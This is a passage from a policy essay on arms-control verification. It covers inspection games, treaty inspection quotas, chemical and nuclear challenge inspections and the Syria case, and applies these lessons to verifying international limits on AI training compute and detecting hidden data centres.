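The formulas so far take the cheater's plan as given, but each side chooses with the other in mind. Mathematicians model this as an inspection game. *Applications of Inspection Games* (Avenhaus, 2004) explains that the inspector wants to deter violations or, failing that, to detect them as surely and as soon as possible, while the inspected party may want to violate the rules without being caught. *Inspection games in arms control* (Avenhaus, Canty and colleagues, 1996) describes an ideal inspection scheme as one that leads the inspected party to behave legally.

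The subject began with arms control. In *A Sampling Inspection Problem in Arms Control Agreements*, a RAND Corporation study, Dresher (1962) asked how an inspector should distribute a limited number of inspections over a fixed period or series of events, such as earth tremors that might be secret nuclear tests. The smallest interesting version has two periods, one inspection and an inspected party that will cheat at most once and sees whether the inspector has come. An inspection during the violation always exposes it. The inspector's payoff is +1 for a detected violation, −1 for an undetected one and 0 for legal behaviour, and the inspected party's payoffs are the opposite.

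What happens in the first period determines the result:

| Inspector's choice in period 1 | Inspected party waits | Inspected party cheats |
|---|---|---|
| Inspects | −1 | +1 |
| Saves the inspection | 0 | −1 |

The top-left entry is −1 because the inspector has already used the inspection, so the party can safely cheat in the second period. The entry below it is 0 because the inspector still has an inspection and would be certain to detect cheating in the second period.

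Any predictable plan gives the inspector −1, because the party can cheat in the period without an inspection. Suppose the inspector comes in the first period with probability *q*. If the party waits, the inspector's average result is −*q*. If the party cheats at once, the result is *q* − (1 − *q*), or 2*q* − 1. The inspector does best by making these equal, so that the party gains nothing by guessing the inspector's plan. This gives *q* = 1/3 and raises the average result from −1 to −1/3. By the same reasoning, the party should cheat in the first period with probability 1/3.

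The inspector saves the inspection two times out of three because an unused inspection still deters violations. *Recursive Inspection Games* (von Stengel, 2014) solves the game for any number of periods, inspections and violations. With one inspection in 12 months and the same payoffs, the inspector should choose each of the first 11 months with probability 1/13 and the last with probability 2/13.

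Even under the best random plan, the inspected party can expect to gain by cheating in this game, because it can act freely once it has seen the inspector use the last inspection. Part of the remedy, which von Stengel traces to work by Michael Maschler in 1966, is for the inspector to announce the probabilities in advance, without revealing the date, and stick to them. In Maschler's version, a detected violation is also bad for the inspector, because the agreement has failed to prevent it, so both sides prefer legal behaviour to a detected violation. If the inspector can commit to the random plan, the inspected party does best to obey the rules as long as any inspections remain. In an AI agreement, letting a future random number select the intervals would commit the verifier in this way.

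A verifier that draws its whole sample from the stored record of one run does not risk running out of inspections. It could run out if the agreement allows, say, four audits a year and it uses each as soon as a run ends. After the fourth, a developer would know that its remaining runs that year would not be audited. The verifier could avoid this by waiting until December and drawing four runs from the whole year's declarations, but it might then learn of a violation in January's run almost a year late.

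## How inspection quotas were negotiated

Parties agree to limit inspections because those being inspected insist on quotas to protect themselves from disruption and spying. The sampling formula can convert a quota into a chance of detection, but governments still have to decide how much doubt they can accept and how many foreign inspectors they can justify at home.

### Three inspections or seven

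The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union began negotiating a ban on nuclear tests in 1958. Distant instruments could detect an underground explosion but could not always distinguish it from an earthquake, so the Western governments wanted to send inspectors to the sites of suspicious events. According to Time's *World Test Ban Chronology*, the Soviet Union offered three inspections a year in August 1960, when the United States was suggesting 20, and withdrew the offer in November 1961. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, revived it in December 1962. By February 1963 the United States had lowered its demand to seven.

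American officials did start from counts of earthquakes. That February William Foster, the head of the US arms control agency, told the director of the CIA, John McCone, to expect 40 or 50 unidentified events a year in the Soviet Union. McCone's note of the conversation, the State Department's *Memorandum for the File* (1963), adds that intelligence might explain as many as half of them. The following table assumes that 25 events remain, that inspectors choose among them at random and that they always recognise the site of a test:

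| Inspections a year | Chance of catching a single secret test | Chance of catching at least one of five |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 12% | 50% |
| 7 | 28% | 84% |
| 10 | 40% | 94% |
| 20 | 80% | over 99% |

The table has no point at which a ban becomes safe. Official American policy was still ten inspections when Foster told McCone that six would be enough. Twelve days later, at a meeting with President Kennedy, Defense Secretary Robert McNamara put the number of suspicious events at about 60 and thought that "6 or 8 to 10" inspections would be enough to rule out a significant test, according to the State Department's *Memorandum for the Record, February 19* (1963).

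Officials disagreed about what counted as a significant violation. Foster's staff accepted that the Soviet Union could probably conduct one or a few small tests undetected, but expected to discover any series large enough to matter. McCone thought that careful planners could avoid detection by spreading a useful series over several places. No quota would have helped with explosions too small for the instruments to register. Foster put that limit at one kiloton in granite but 10 to 20 kilotons in tuff, a soft volcanic rock. In *Memorandum From the President's Special Assistant for Science and Technology*, Jerome Wiesner, the president's science adviser, expected unmanned seismic stations on Soviet territory to reduce the number of inspections needed, but not to zero.

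The Soviet figure had no such basis. Khrushchev wrote in January 1963 that he considered inspection unnecessary and was offering two or three visits only to get an agreement. That spring Moscow sent Robert Kennedy a longer explanation, titled *Message From the Soviet Ministry of Foreign Affairs to the Soviet Ambassador* in State Department records. In it, Moscow called two or three inspections "a substantial maximum", said the further American demands were a cover for espionage, and asked why Soviet policy should follow the moods of individual American senators.

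Both leaders needed support at home for any quota. Kennedy needed two-thirds of the Senate to approve a treaty. Khrushchev had already used some of his authority to win support for three inspections, because he believed that the American negotiator Arthur Dean had offered to settle for two to four. Kennedy (1963), in *Letter to Chairman Khrushchev on Nuclear Testing*, replied that Dean had mentioned only eight to ten. Dean had held the conversations informally and without an interpreter. Norman Cousins, a magazine editor who carried messages between the two leaders, recalled Khrushchev complaining that he had persuaded his Central Committee to accept three inspections and the Americans had then asked for six (American Archive of Public Broadcasting, *War and Peace in the Nuclear Age; Interview with Norman Cousins, 1986*, 1986). Wittner, in *Looking Back*, writes that Khrushchev felt betrayed.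 A compromise at five would have forced him to go back to his colleagues and ask them to accept more.

The two sides also disagreed about what to settle first. Khrushchev wanted to start with the number of inspections and thought the rest would follow easily. Kennedy and the British prime minister, Harold Macmillan, doubted that anyone could agree on a number before knowing how inspections would work. Their doubt was reasonable, because one inspection could mean a short visit to one spot or a search of a whole district. Their joint letter of April 1963, in the State Department's *Telegram From the Department of State to the Embassy in the Soviet* (1963), raised an idea from the neutral countries at the talks, which was to agree on a quota covering several years that could be used more flexibly than an annual one.

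Nothing came of this. On 15 July Khrushchev withdrew even his offer of two or three inspections, and the negotiators turned to a treaty banning tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, which required no on-site inspections. The State Department's *Summary of Print Volume VII* records that the Senate approved it by 80 votes to 19, and that the United States had begun preparing larger underground tests the month before.

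*Proving the Negative* (Daley 2026), an essay on what arms control can teach designers of AI agreements, calls both numbers political judgments about how much uncertainty each government should accept. That description fits the Soviet figure of three better than the American figure of seven, although the earthquake counts let Washington choose almost any number from six to ten. The gap between the two figures was probably not the only reason the wider ban failed. In their message, the Soviets objected just as strongly to the flights and ground surveys that might accompany each inspection, and Cousins doubted that Congress would have accepted more than the limited treaty.

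### Yearly numbers in the missile treaties

By 1987 the Soviet Union had dropped its objection to inspectors, and the INF Treaty set a quota that shrank on a timetable. According to the State Department's International Information Programs office, each side could make 20 short-notice inspections a year for the first three years, 15 a year for the next five and 10 a year for the last five. This allowed each side 185 inspections by the time they ended on 31 May 2001. The quota did not cover the first check of each side's declared missiles, visits to watch the destruction of missiles and the closing of bases, or permanent monitoring at a missile factory. The quota first fell just as the two countries finished destroying their missiles, after which inspectors mainly had to check that none had reappeared.

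START I had a much longer list of inspection types than New START, including inspections of the first declaration and its updates, new facilities, suspect sites, mobile missiles returning from an exercise, and closed bases. Congressional Research Service's *The New START Treaty* (2017) attributes many of START I's provisions to the suspicion of the late Cold War, when negotiators did most of their work on it. START I set a yearly quota of 28 short-notice inspections. Up to 15 could check updated data or suspect sites, 10 could count the re-entry vehicles on missiles, and three could go to places that a party had removed from its declaration.

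New START cut the yearly quota from 28 inspections under START I to 18. Ten were Type One inspections, at bases with deployed weapons, and eight were Type Two, at sites with only non-deployed ones. During the American ratification debate, critics objected to the lower number. Supporters answered that a Type One inspection combined a data check with a re-entry vehicle count, which had taken two visits under START I. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation sets out this calculation, in which ten double inspections and eight single ones equal the old 28. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Verification of New START* adds that Russia had far fewer sites left to inspect. The Obama administration counted 35, compared with 70 in the Soviet Union when START I was signed, so the yearly quota rose from 40% of the number of sites to 51%.

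The supporters were right about the amount of information, and the number of warhead checks stayed at ten. But a combined inspection is still one visit to one base on one date, so there were fewer dates on which a team might arrive to compare the missiles with the database. Whether that mattered depended on how quickly Russia could have moved something out of sight, which the sum of 28 does not measure.

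By October of the second treaty year, the United States had used 14 of its 18 inspections and Russia 12, according to *New START Treaty Inspection Activities Treaty Year Two*. The United States had only one Type One inspection left for the remaining four months or so, a risk identified in von Stengel's work on inspection games.

In *Trust but Quantify*, Wan, Miars and colleagues scored the verification rules of 31 arms control agreements from 0 to 100. START I scored highest at 58.7, followed by New START at 56.8 and the INF Treaty at 53.7. The score reflects the kinds of inspection and the depth of access but not the number of visits, so the loss of ten inspections a year between START I and New START could hardly affect the result. Treaties on more dangerous weapons scored about 14 points higher on average, but there were many exceptions. Wan and colleagues think the politics of each negotiation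 explains these exceptions better than the danger of the weapons does. Most of the highest-scoring agreements were between Washington and Moscow, which had similar reasons to demand access and similar power to insist on it.

### Quotas that follow the declaration

In 1990, 22 countries signed the Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe (CFE), which limited tanks, artillery and aircraft. Its members ranged from Luxembourg to the Soviet Union, so the equal numbers of inspections that suited two countries with similar arsenals would not have suited them. Negotiators instead gave each country a "passive quota", the number of inspections it had to receive, calculated as a percentage of its "objects of verification". These were mostly units about the size of a regiment, along with depots and similar sites.

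The quota was 20% of these objects during the first 120 days, when inspectors were checking the original declarations. It fell to 10% a year for the three years in which countries destroyed their surplus weapons, rose to 20% for another 120 days to check what remained, and then settled at 15% a year. A country with 200 objects therefore had to accept 40 inspections in the first 120 days and 30 a year in the final phase. No single country could use more than half of another's quota, so allies had to share the inspections among themselves.

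A falsely declared unit had a 15% chance of being inspected in an ordinary year, whatever the size of the army. If ten units were falsely declared, inspectors had about an 80% chance of visiting at least one. Under a percentage quota, however, a country can reduce the number of inspections it receives by leaving units out of its declaration.

The Chemical Weapons Convention combines several limits. A site with Schedule 2 chemicals becomes liable to routine inspection at ten times the amount that makes it declarable, and may receive at most two such inspections a year. The same limit of two applies to each site that makes Schedule 3 or other organic chemicals, but here the convention also caps the total for each country:

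yearly maximum = 3 + 5% of the country's declared sites of these kinds, or 20, whichever is lower

| Declared sites | Maximum inspections a year | Share of sites |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 4 | 20% |
| 100 | 8 | 8% |
| 340 | 20 | 6% |
| 1,000 | 20 | 2% |

The cap favours countries with large chemical industries. A country with 20 sites that received its maximum number of inspections would have each site inspected every five years on average, compared with every 50 years for a country with 1,000 sites. Challenge inspections do not count towards any of these limits.

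The OPCW decides how often to reinspect Schedule 2 sites based on the risk it sees in the chemicals and the plant. It chooses other sites by a weighted random draw, usually with a computer. The weights are meant to spread inspections fairly across regions and to reflect what the inspectorate knows about each plant. For plants that make other organic chemicals, the convention adds proposals from member states as a factor, but the details were left for later, and members were still arguing about them ten years after the convention took effect. The budget that members approved also limited inspections. In the late 2010s it paid for 241 industrial inspections a year, when about 5,000 sites were subject to inspection.

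### Limiting inspectors' time

The model agreement for IAEA inspections limits the time that inspectors may spend at a plant. Its unit is the person-day, a day on which one inspector has access for up to eight hours, and 300 of these make a person-year. Plants with very little nuclear material may receive one routine inspection a year. For the rest, paragraph 80 sets these yearly maximums:

- reactors and sealed stores: one-sixth of a person-year, or 50 person-days
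- other plants with plutonium or uranium enriched above 5%: 30 × √*E* person-days, with the maximum never set below 1.5 person-years
- all other plants: one-third of a person-year plus 0.4 × *E* person-days

*E* is the plant's inventory or yearly throughput, whichever is larger, measured in "effective kilograms". A kilogram of plutonium is one effective kilogram. Uranium enriched to 1% or more is counted as its weight in kilograms multiplied by the square of its enrichment, so a kilogram of weapons-grade uranium counts several hundred times as much as a kilogram of reactor fuel.

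The imaginary plutonium plant described earlier receives 600 kg a year. Its maximum is 30 × √600, or 735 person-days, enough for two inspectors to be there every day. A plant that makes 400 tonnes of reactor fuel at 4% enrichment has an *E* of 640 and a maximum of 356 person-days. Because of the square root, doubling the plutonium plant's throughput would raise its maximum by only 41%.

These formulas do not include a detection probability, and inspectors seldom come near the limits. The IAEA's *Supplementary Document to the Report on The Conceptualization and Development of Safeguards* (2014) explains that for certain types of plant the maximum is often much higher than the agency needs. The agency agrees with each state on a lower figure for the effort it plans to use. An advantage of a generous ceiling over a tight quota is that the agency could adopt new methods and change its priorities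 for decades without renegotiating paragraph 80.

From the late 1980s, the IAEA decided how much to inspect using standard criteria for each type of plant and material. It therefore spent much of its time in countries with many plants, such as Canada, Germany and Japan, regardless of how little suspicion they raised. The state-level approach considers a country as a whole. If a state has an Additional Protocol and the IAEA has found no sign of diversion or undeclared activity, the agency can inspect declared plants less often or less intensively. By 2014, it had individual state-level plans for 53 states.

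The agency insisted that it wanted to use inspection effort better within each state, not shift it from one group of states to another. But a relative shift was hard to avoid, because states that had earned reductions received less attention while the standard criteria still applied to the others. Some governments worried that inspectors would start to favour politically convenient countries. The agency responded with a closed list of six technical and legal factors, including a state's nuclear industry and the quality of its own accounting. A fixed quota avoids this argument, but it commits inspectors to a level of effort in Canada based on its number of reactors.

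### What an AI quota could count

An agreement on training runs could limit the number of visits, as the missile treaties did. Visits are easy to count, and some tasks need a person in the building, such as reading serial numbers or examining the seals on network devices. But equal quotas would favour the side that declared more runs. If the United States declared 40 runs and China 10, auditing four runs in each country would cover 10% of the American runs and 40% of the Chinese ones. Every visit also exposes the building's layout and staff, even if inspectors check only a tiny sample. And because the amount checked in a visit isn't fixed, a verifier with few visits would try to fit more into each one, as New START's negotiators agreed to do.

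Replayed FLOP would better measure how much checking has taken place. If the replay happens in a trusted cluster, a developer reveals little more when the verifier repeats 3% of a run than when it repeats 1%. Replaying more mainly takes more computing time. Suppose a country declares ten runs of 10^26 FLOP a year, each divided into 10,000 intervals, and the verifier wants a 95% chance of catching 100 false intervals anywhere among them. It needs to replay about 2,950 intervals, or 3 × 10^25 FLOP. With chips that each perform 10^15 operations per second at 40% utilisation, this would take about 2,300 chip-years. A cluster that could finish the work in a year would not be small, and the two sides would have to agree who pays for it.

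A quota on the number of records inspectors may read would address developers' fears most directly. Neither bytes nor files would be a fair unit, because a page of training settings can reveal more than a terabyte of web text does. A developer could also split its records into small pieces to use up the quota faster. The agreement could prevent this by defining one record as everything needed to understand one interval of training. Even with a yearly limit, inspectors could piece together a company's methods from a few records each year, so a developer might reasonably ask for a limit on the total over several years.

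A quota of investigator-hours, the equivalent of the IAEA's person-days, would let the verifier spend more time on anything that looked odd. The agreement would have to exclude time inspectors spend waiting for files, or a developer could use up the quota by responding slowly. It would be harder to account for changes in how much inspectors can do in an hour. An inspector with a good AI system can examine far more code in that time than one without, which favours the side with the better system. Daley expects improved analysis to increase both the chance of detection and the amount that inspectors can infer about matters outside the agreement. Inspectors with a quota of 1,000 hours might therefore learn much more in the fifth year than the parties expected when they signed.

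An agreement could also set no quota. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes banning training runs above 10^24 FLOP, monitoring those above 10^22 and, at first, giving inspectors continuing physical access to the chips. This would end negotiations over the number of inspections, but it would be far more intrusive than the missile treaties were. Under the INF Treaty, each side permanently monitored the gates of only one factory in the other's country.

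### When the number of runs doubles

A fixed quota becomes less useful as the activity it covers grows. The INF quota fell while missile numbers were also falling, but AI developers may declare more runs every year. The next table compares four rules for choosing how many runs to audit in full, with the number of runs rounded down and the share of runs audited in brackets.

| Rule | 16 runs | 32 runs | 64 runs |
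|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed number | 4 (25%) | 4 (13%) | 4 (6%) |
| Chemical convention's formula, 3 + 5% | 3 (19%) | 4 (13%) | 6 (9%) |
| Square root of the number of runs | 4 (25%) | 5 (16%) | 8 (13%) |
| Fixed share, as in the CFE Treaty | 4 (25%) | 8 (25%) | 16 (25%) |

The percentage in the table is the chance that a single rule-breaking run is audited. If the number of audits is fixed, this chance halves each time the number of runs doubles.

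A fixed amount of replay weakens more gradually at first. In the example with ten runs, 2,950 replays gave a 95% chance of finding at least one of the 100 false intervals. The same quota gives a 77% chance with 20 runs and 52% with 40, so the verifier would lose almost half its chance of detection under an unchanged agreement. If the quota were instead 3% of all declared FLOP, the chance would stay at 95%, but the trusted cluster would have to double each time the number of runs doubled.

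Setting the quota as a share of declared FLOP also has an advantage over using a share of declared runs, because a developer can change the number of runs by splitting or merging them without changing the total computation. As with the CFE percentages, however, leaving some activity undeclared shrinks the quota, so the verifier would need the compute accounts to check the declared total.

Growth also strengthens the case for the multi-year quota that the neutral countries suggested in 1963. A verifier allowed 12 audits over three years could save some from a quiet year for a year with many large runs. But it could also use all 12 in the first year, so the parties would probably want an annual maximum too.

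Governments may refuse a large quota at the start. Baker notes that all the strongest nuclear verification systems followed weaker ones, and recommends beginning with a limited system that can expand. A low percentage of declared FLOP would fit that advice if the agreement also set dates for raising it, as the INF Treaty set dates for reducing its quota. Under a percentage quota, American companies would undergo four times as much inspection as China's because they have four times as much declared computation, and the American government would have to explain this to Congress.

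## Challenge inspections and undeclared sites

A larger quota lets inspectors check more of a declaration, but it doesn't help them find sites the declaration leaves out. According to the Office of Technology Assessment, Iraq ran parts of its secret nuclear weapon programme near research sites that IAEA inspectors were already visiting, and the visits did not reveal it. The office concluded that making sure a state has no undeclared plants probably matters more than slightly improving checks at declared ones, as long as those checks stay good enough to make theft unattractive. To look beyond declared sites, inspectors need a right of access and a reason to pick one place over another.

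### The clock of a chemical challenge inspection

Under the Chemical Weapons Convention's *Article IX Consultations, Cooperation and Fact-Finding*, any member may demand an inspection of any place on another member's territory, declared or not, and the inspected state may not refuse. The requesting state names the country, the airport or other point of entry, the type of site, the suspected violation and the information behind the suspicion, but it can withhold the exact location until shortly before the team arrives. The convention sets no standard of proof. *The Conduct of Challenge Inspections Under the Chemical Weapons Convention* (Tucker, 2002) reports an expert workshop's view that a "concern" is enough and that the requesting state need not reveal its sources.

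The detailed timetable is in the convention's Verification Annex, under *Part X Challenge Inspections Pursuant to Article IX*. These are the latest times it allows at an undeclared site:

| Hours from the team's arrival in the country | Step |
|---|---|
| −12 | The inspected state learns which site the team will visit |
| 12 | The inspected state starts recording vehicles that leave the site |
| 36 | The team reaches the site and begins watching the exits itself |
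| 108 | The inspectors go in |
| 192 | The inspection ends, after at most 84 hours, unless the inspected state agrees to extend it |

A government that uses every permitted delay can therefore keep inspectors out for five days after learning where they are going. The wait is much shorter at many declared sites, where the maximum is 27 hours after the team arrives, according to a table in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Chemical Weapons Convention Bulletin* (2006).

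Most of the extra time is for arguing over the site's boundary. The accuser draws one, and the inspected state may propose a larger one around it. The larger boundary can keep inspectors away from sensitive buildings while they wait, but it also creates more places to hide things. If the two sides still disagree after 72 hours at the site, the larger boundary applies, but the inspected state must still let inspectors into the original area by hour 108. Under the rules of managed access, the two sides negotiate how much the inspectors may see there.

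Exit monitoring is a weak point. For the first 24 hours after receiving notice, the inspected state has no duty to record what leaves. It then keeps its own record until the team arrives. According to Tucker, the OPCW considered this arrangement "utterly lacking in credibility". After the inspectors take over, they are still not allowed to search people or private cars on their way out. The OPCW estimated that a team could collect and analyse only about five to seven samples on site, so inspectors would have to choose carefully where to look.

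### A vote to stop and a vote to start

The OPCW's 41-member Executive Council can stop a challenge inspection within 12 hours of receiving the request if it finds the request frivolous, abusive or clearly outside the convention's scope. Stopping it requires the votes of three-quarters of all members, or 31, and neither the requesting state nor the state to be inspected may take part in the decision. If both sit on the council, 39 members can vote, and the inspection goes ahead if at least nine of them oppose the motion, abstain or stay away.

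If the convention had instead required 31 votes to start an inspection, the same nine could have prevented it just as easily. The default matters because diplomats are often slow, and under the convention's rule every delay helps the inspection go ahead. The workshop's participants noted that many council members' representatives worked in Brussels, not The Hague, and might not get there or receive instructions from home within 12 hours.

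The draft agreement by Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute models its challenge inspections on the chemical convention but reverses the convention's rule for approving them. Its Executive Council, which would initially consist of the United States and China, must approve each inspection by consensus, so the draft as written would let either country veto an inspection of its own territory. In other respects the draft is stricter than the convention. The inspected state must open the site within 24 hours of the council's decision. Until it opens, officials may search people as well as vehicles leaving the site. Both the accuser and the accused must approve the inspectors, and no country has to accept more than 20 challenge inspections a year.

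The two countries could let each side demand inspections without a vote until it had used up its quota. They could not copy the convention's vote, because the accuser and the accused cannot vote under that rule and there would be no other members. The draft's limit of 20 inspections a year would already protect both sides from harassment, so the veto adds little except a way to refuse inspections.

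### Why nobody has demanded one

The bar for requesting a challenge inspection is low, but *The Verification Regime within and outside the Chemical Weapons Convention* (Bertha, 2021) found that no member had requested one in about 25 years, and there is no sign that any had by late 2026. By 2002 the United States had repeatedly accused Iran of violations, and Cuba had accused the United States of violating the convention at Guantanamo Bay, but neither accuser asked for an inspection.

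Governments may fear that an inspection will find nothing, which would embarrass the accuser and might wrongly clear the accused. Tucker thought inspectors were unlikely to find weapons filled with chemicals, although they might find a revealing pattern of discrepancies. This fear is a plausible explanation in the American dispute with Iran, because an untested accusation can stand for years. The fear also grows with time because, Bertha argues, each year without a request raises expectations of the first one. The workshop's participants would have liked one or two inspections a year, so that a request no longer seemed extraordinary. But fear of finding nothing is a poor explanation for Syria, where investigators had already established that someone was using chemical weapons.

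The accused country might also retaliate by demanding an inspection in return. That would worry the United States, which has many secret military sites, more than a small country with nothing to hide. Yet no small country has requested an inspection either. Many lack the intelligence services to identify a suspicious site, so it is hard to tell whether they fear retaliation or just don't know which sites to inspect.

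A government that does have intelligence may not want to share it. Workshop participants expected anything shown to the council to leak. They pointed out that a request can be vague, but the inspectors would need precise information to find anything in 84 hours. The accuser would have to trust the inspectors with that information. This concern also carries less weight for Syria, where doctors, journalists and victims provided a lot of public evidence.

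Another explanation is that powerful allies protect violators. Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari write in *How Should We "Inspect" Artificial Intelligence?* that governments have not used challenge inspections against a violator with a great-power patron. Russia did protect the Syrian president, Bashar al-Assad, but it had only one of the 31 votes needed to stop an inspection. It had more power over what came afterwards, and in 2017 it vetoed the renewal of a UN investigation that had blamed Syria for a sarin attack. An ally's protection therefore discourages accusers mainly by making a finding seem useless.

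Finally, governments have less drastic options. A member can ask another for an explanation, directly or through the council, and the other must answer within ten days. According to the workshop, many countries would take a challenge request without such talks as an insult. The availability of other options best explains the Syrian case, where new investigative missions took the place of a challenge inspection. Fears of failure and retaliation seem more plausible explanations for the disputes between the United States, Iran and Cuba, but none of these governments has said publicly which consideration was decisive. The threat of an inspection may also have deterred some violations elsewhere, though it did not deter Assad.

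### What governments did in Syria

In September 2013 a UN mission confirmed a large chemical attack on Ghouta, near Damascus, and Syria joined the convention as part of a deal between the United States and Russia. The OPCW's council set up a special procedure for the new member. Any state could name a site that it linked to the Syrian weapons programme, and inspectors would go there without delay unless the Director-General, the head of the OPCW, thought the visit unwarranted. Bertha found no record that anyone ever used it. Instead, the work fell to a series of missions:

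- The Declaration Assessment Team, formed in 2014, questioned Syria about gaps in its declaration, which Syria had already begun to amend.
- The Fact-Finding Mission, also from 2014, established whether attackers had used chemical weapons but not who they were.
- The Joint Investigative Mechanism, which the UN Security Council created in 2015, named those responsible until Russia's veto ended it.
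- The Investigation and Identification Team took over that task after a vote of the convention's members in 2018.

In 2020 this last team found reasonable grounds to believe that Syrian government forces were responsible for several attacks in March 2017. Arms Control Law's *Syria stands formally accused of violating the Chemical Weapons Convention* notes that the OPCW's staff had never before formally accused a member of using chemical weapons.

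The Fact-Finding Mission could start work without waiting for a government to accuse Syria, but it still needed access to the sites. After an attack on Douma in April 2018, its team waited in the country for almost a week before reaching the site. The United States and its allies bombed Syria in response. Greengarden (2019) argues in *Requesting a Challenge Inspection Against Syria Under the Chemical Weapons Convention* that they should have requested a challenge inspection instead. Under the convention's rules, an inspection team would have entered within 108 hours of arriving, but a government willing to ignore the ban on chemical weapons might have ignored that deadline too.

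These missions did not uncover everything that Syria had hidden. *Chemical Security Is National Security* (Koblentz, 2026) recounts that the OPCW verified the destruction of the declared stockpile by 2014, but Assad went on using chemical weapons. Serious progress came only after rebels overthrew him in December 2024. *Syria destroys 42 bombs in chemical stockpile purge* (Al-Monitor, 2026) reports that OPCW inspectors confirmed a new find in May 2026 and that by September they had confirmed the destruction of at least 42 aerial bombs, the first such destruction since 2014. Since the OPCW had already accounted for the declared stockpile, these bombs were presumably never part of it. They stayed hidden for over a decade even though inspectors watched Syria more closely than almost any other country.

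The OPCW rewarded the new government's cooperation by restoring Syria's voting rights in July (Euronews, *Global chemical weapons watchdog reinstates Syria's voting rights*, 2026). But *US arrears leave chemical weapons watchdog facing budget crisis* (Deutsch, 2026) reports that the OPCW may have to pause the destruction of chemical weapons in Syria because it is missing a quarter of its €83 million budget, mostly due to unpaid American contributions.

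### Special inspections and complementary access

Under its comprehensive safeguards agreements, the IAEA can request a special inspection anywhere it has reason to suspect nuclear activity, even if no government has made an accusation. It must consult the state and get its permission, but if the state refuses, the agency can take the matter to the UN Security Council. After the discoveries in Iraq, the agency's board confirmed in 1992 that special inspections could extend to undeclared sites.

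The agency carried out a special inspection in Romania that year at the invitation of the new government, which wanted to clear up the previous regime's secret separation of a small amount of plutonium. The inspection therefore hardly tested what happens when a state has something to hide.

In 1992, IAEA inspectors took samples at North Korea's declared plant that suggested the country had separated plutonium more often than it admitted. Satellite pictures showed two nearby sites that seemed to hold waste from this work, and in February 1993 the agency asked for a special inspection of both. North Korea refused and announced in March that it would leave the NPT. The agency appears not to have demanded a special inspection since. Still, checking a declared plant had helped inspectors work out where to look for undeclared material.

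The Additional Protocol of 1997 introduced a milder tool called complementary access. *Deterring Nuclear Proliferation* (Rosenthal, Fishbone and colleagues, 2019) sorts the places open to this kind of access into four groups: the sites of nuclear plants, including closed ones; places with nuclear material exempt from ordinary inspections; places that do nuclear work without nuclear material, such as factories making centrifuge parts; and all other locations. Inspectors usually give 24 hours' notice, or as little as two hours for a building on a site they are already visiting. On nuclear sites they can choose which buildings to visit without alleging anything, but at most other places they need a question or inconsistency to resolve.

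The IAEA typically makes more than 100 complementary access visits a year, because governments don't take them as accusations. The visits are less useful against a hidden plant far from any declared site. Inspectors there must start by taking environmental samples, such as dust or soil, and may look around or use radiation detectors only if the samples do not settle the question. A state that cannot let them in may offer a neighbouring location instead. In an AI agreement, complementary access might let inspectors enter any building on the campus of a declared data centre, or inspect a warehouse that the register lists as storage for unused chips.

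### Who inspects whom

In April 2026, the Alva Myrdal Centre at Uppsala University ran a two-day event where researchers studied its database of arms control agreements. Andersson Sundén and colleagues analysed 99 verification mechanisms in 33 treaties concluded between 1959 and 2015. States inspected each other under 95% of the mechanisms in two-country treaties. In treaties with more members, international organisations supplied the inspectors for 47% of the mechanisms. *Who Watches?*, by Chennery, Rakhmatulla and colleagues, covered the same 99 mechanisms but counted 31 agreements. It reported that states inspected each other under 58 of the 61 mechanisms in two-country treaties.

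Organisations had an even larger role when the purpose was to investigate a suspicion. They were responsible for nine of the 13 challenge verifications in the data, but only 21% of all mechanisms. Chennery and colleagues take this as a sign that credibility matters most in hostile situations, since an accused state can more easily dismiss a rival's inspectors as biased. However, 13 cases is a small sample, and the database records what treaties allow rather than what anyone has done, so the chemical convention's unused procedure counts the same as inspections that happened hundreds of times.

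All ten clauses in the database that bar states from interfering with each other's satellites and other means of surveillance come from two-country treaties, as do all seven bans on deliberate concealment. But Scher and colleagues include both in their draft for many countries, and point to similar language in the 1996 treaty banning nuclear tests, which is open to all states. They would also protect whistleblowers and offer them and their families asylum, because the nuclear treaties do not shield informants from their own governments.

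### Triggers without an accuser

Andersson Sundén and colleagues want a challenge inspection to begin automatically when monitoring data look suspicious, so that no government has to accuse a powerful state or its ally. A new international organisation would watch electricity grids, chip exports, patterns of cloud computing use and data that companies volunteer. It would still inspect declared sites and respond to governments' requests.

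How well this would work depends on how often innocent sites trigger an alarm, which nobody knows. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) found no published false alarm rate for detecting AI training by its power use. Software has recognised training jobs with 95% accuracy from measurements such as power and network traffic, but only where the data centre cooperated. Researchers have not systematically tested it against an operator that disguises training.

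Even a good detector would raise many false alarms, because hidden data centres are rare. Suppose it monitors 2,000 large electricity users, five of which are secret AI data centres, and flags 95% of the secret centres and 5% of the other users. It would raise about 105 alarms, of which only about five would be genuine. Inspecting every flagged site would take far more than the 20 visits a year that Scher and colleagues allow in each country. The OPCW has about 100 inspectors, and inspecting the fictional chemical complex in Tucker's workshop required 30 inspectors at once.

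The organisation could reduce false alarms by requiring two independent signs, such as high power use and a delivery of chips not accounted for in the register. If the second sign also appeared at 95% of the secret sites and 5% of the others, about ten sites would show both signs, and half of those would be secret sites. The organisation could also respond to an alarm by first sending an automatic request for an explanation, due in ten days as under the Chemical Weapons Convention. A cryptocurrency-mining company could use that time to invite someone to look at its machines, and a large data centre would be hard to remove before the deadline.

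Automatic triggers would still leave governments with ways to obstruct an inspection. Governments would argue over the thresholds instead of over accusations, and a state that controls its own grid could supply false data about it. A trigger also cannot force a state to admit inspectors. The IAEA did not need a formal accusation from any state to demand its special inspection in North Korea, but North Korea still refused. Triggers would help most where a state is willing to admit inspectors but no rival wants to request the inspection.

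### Signs of a hidden data centre

A large data centre is hard to conceal because it uses a lot of electricity and turns nearly all of it into heat, which infrared cameras can detect from a distance. How much depends on the size of the run. The next table assumes that a hidden run lasts 90 days on chips that perform 10^15 operations per second at 40% utilisation, and that each chip draws 1.4 kilowatts including its share of the cooling:

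| Hidden run (FLOP) | Chips | Power | Equivalent in American homes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^24 | 320 | 0.45 MW | 360 |
| 10^25 | 3,200 | 4.5 MW | 3,600 |
| 10^26 | 32,000 | 45 MW | 36,000 |

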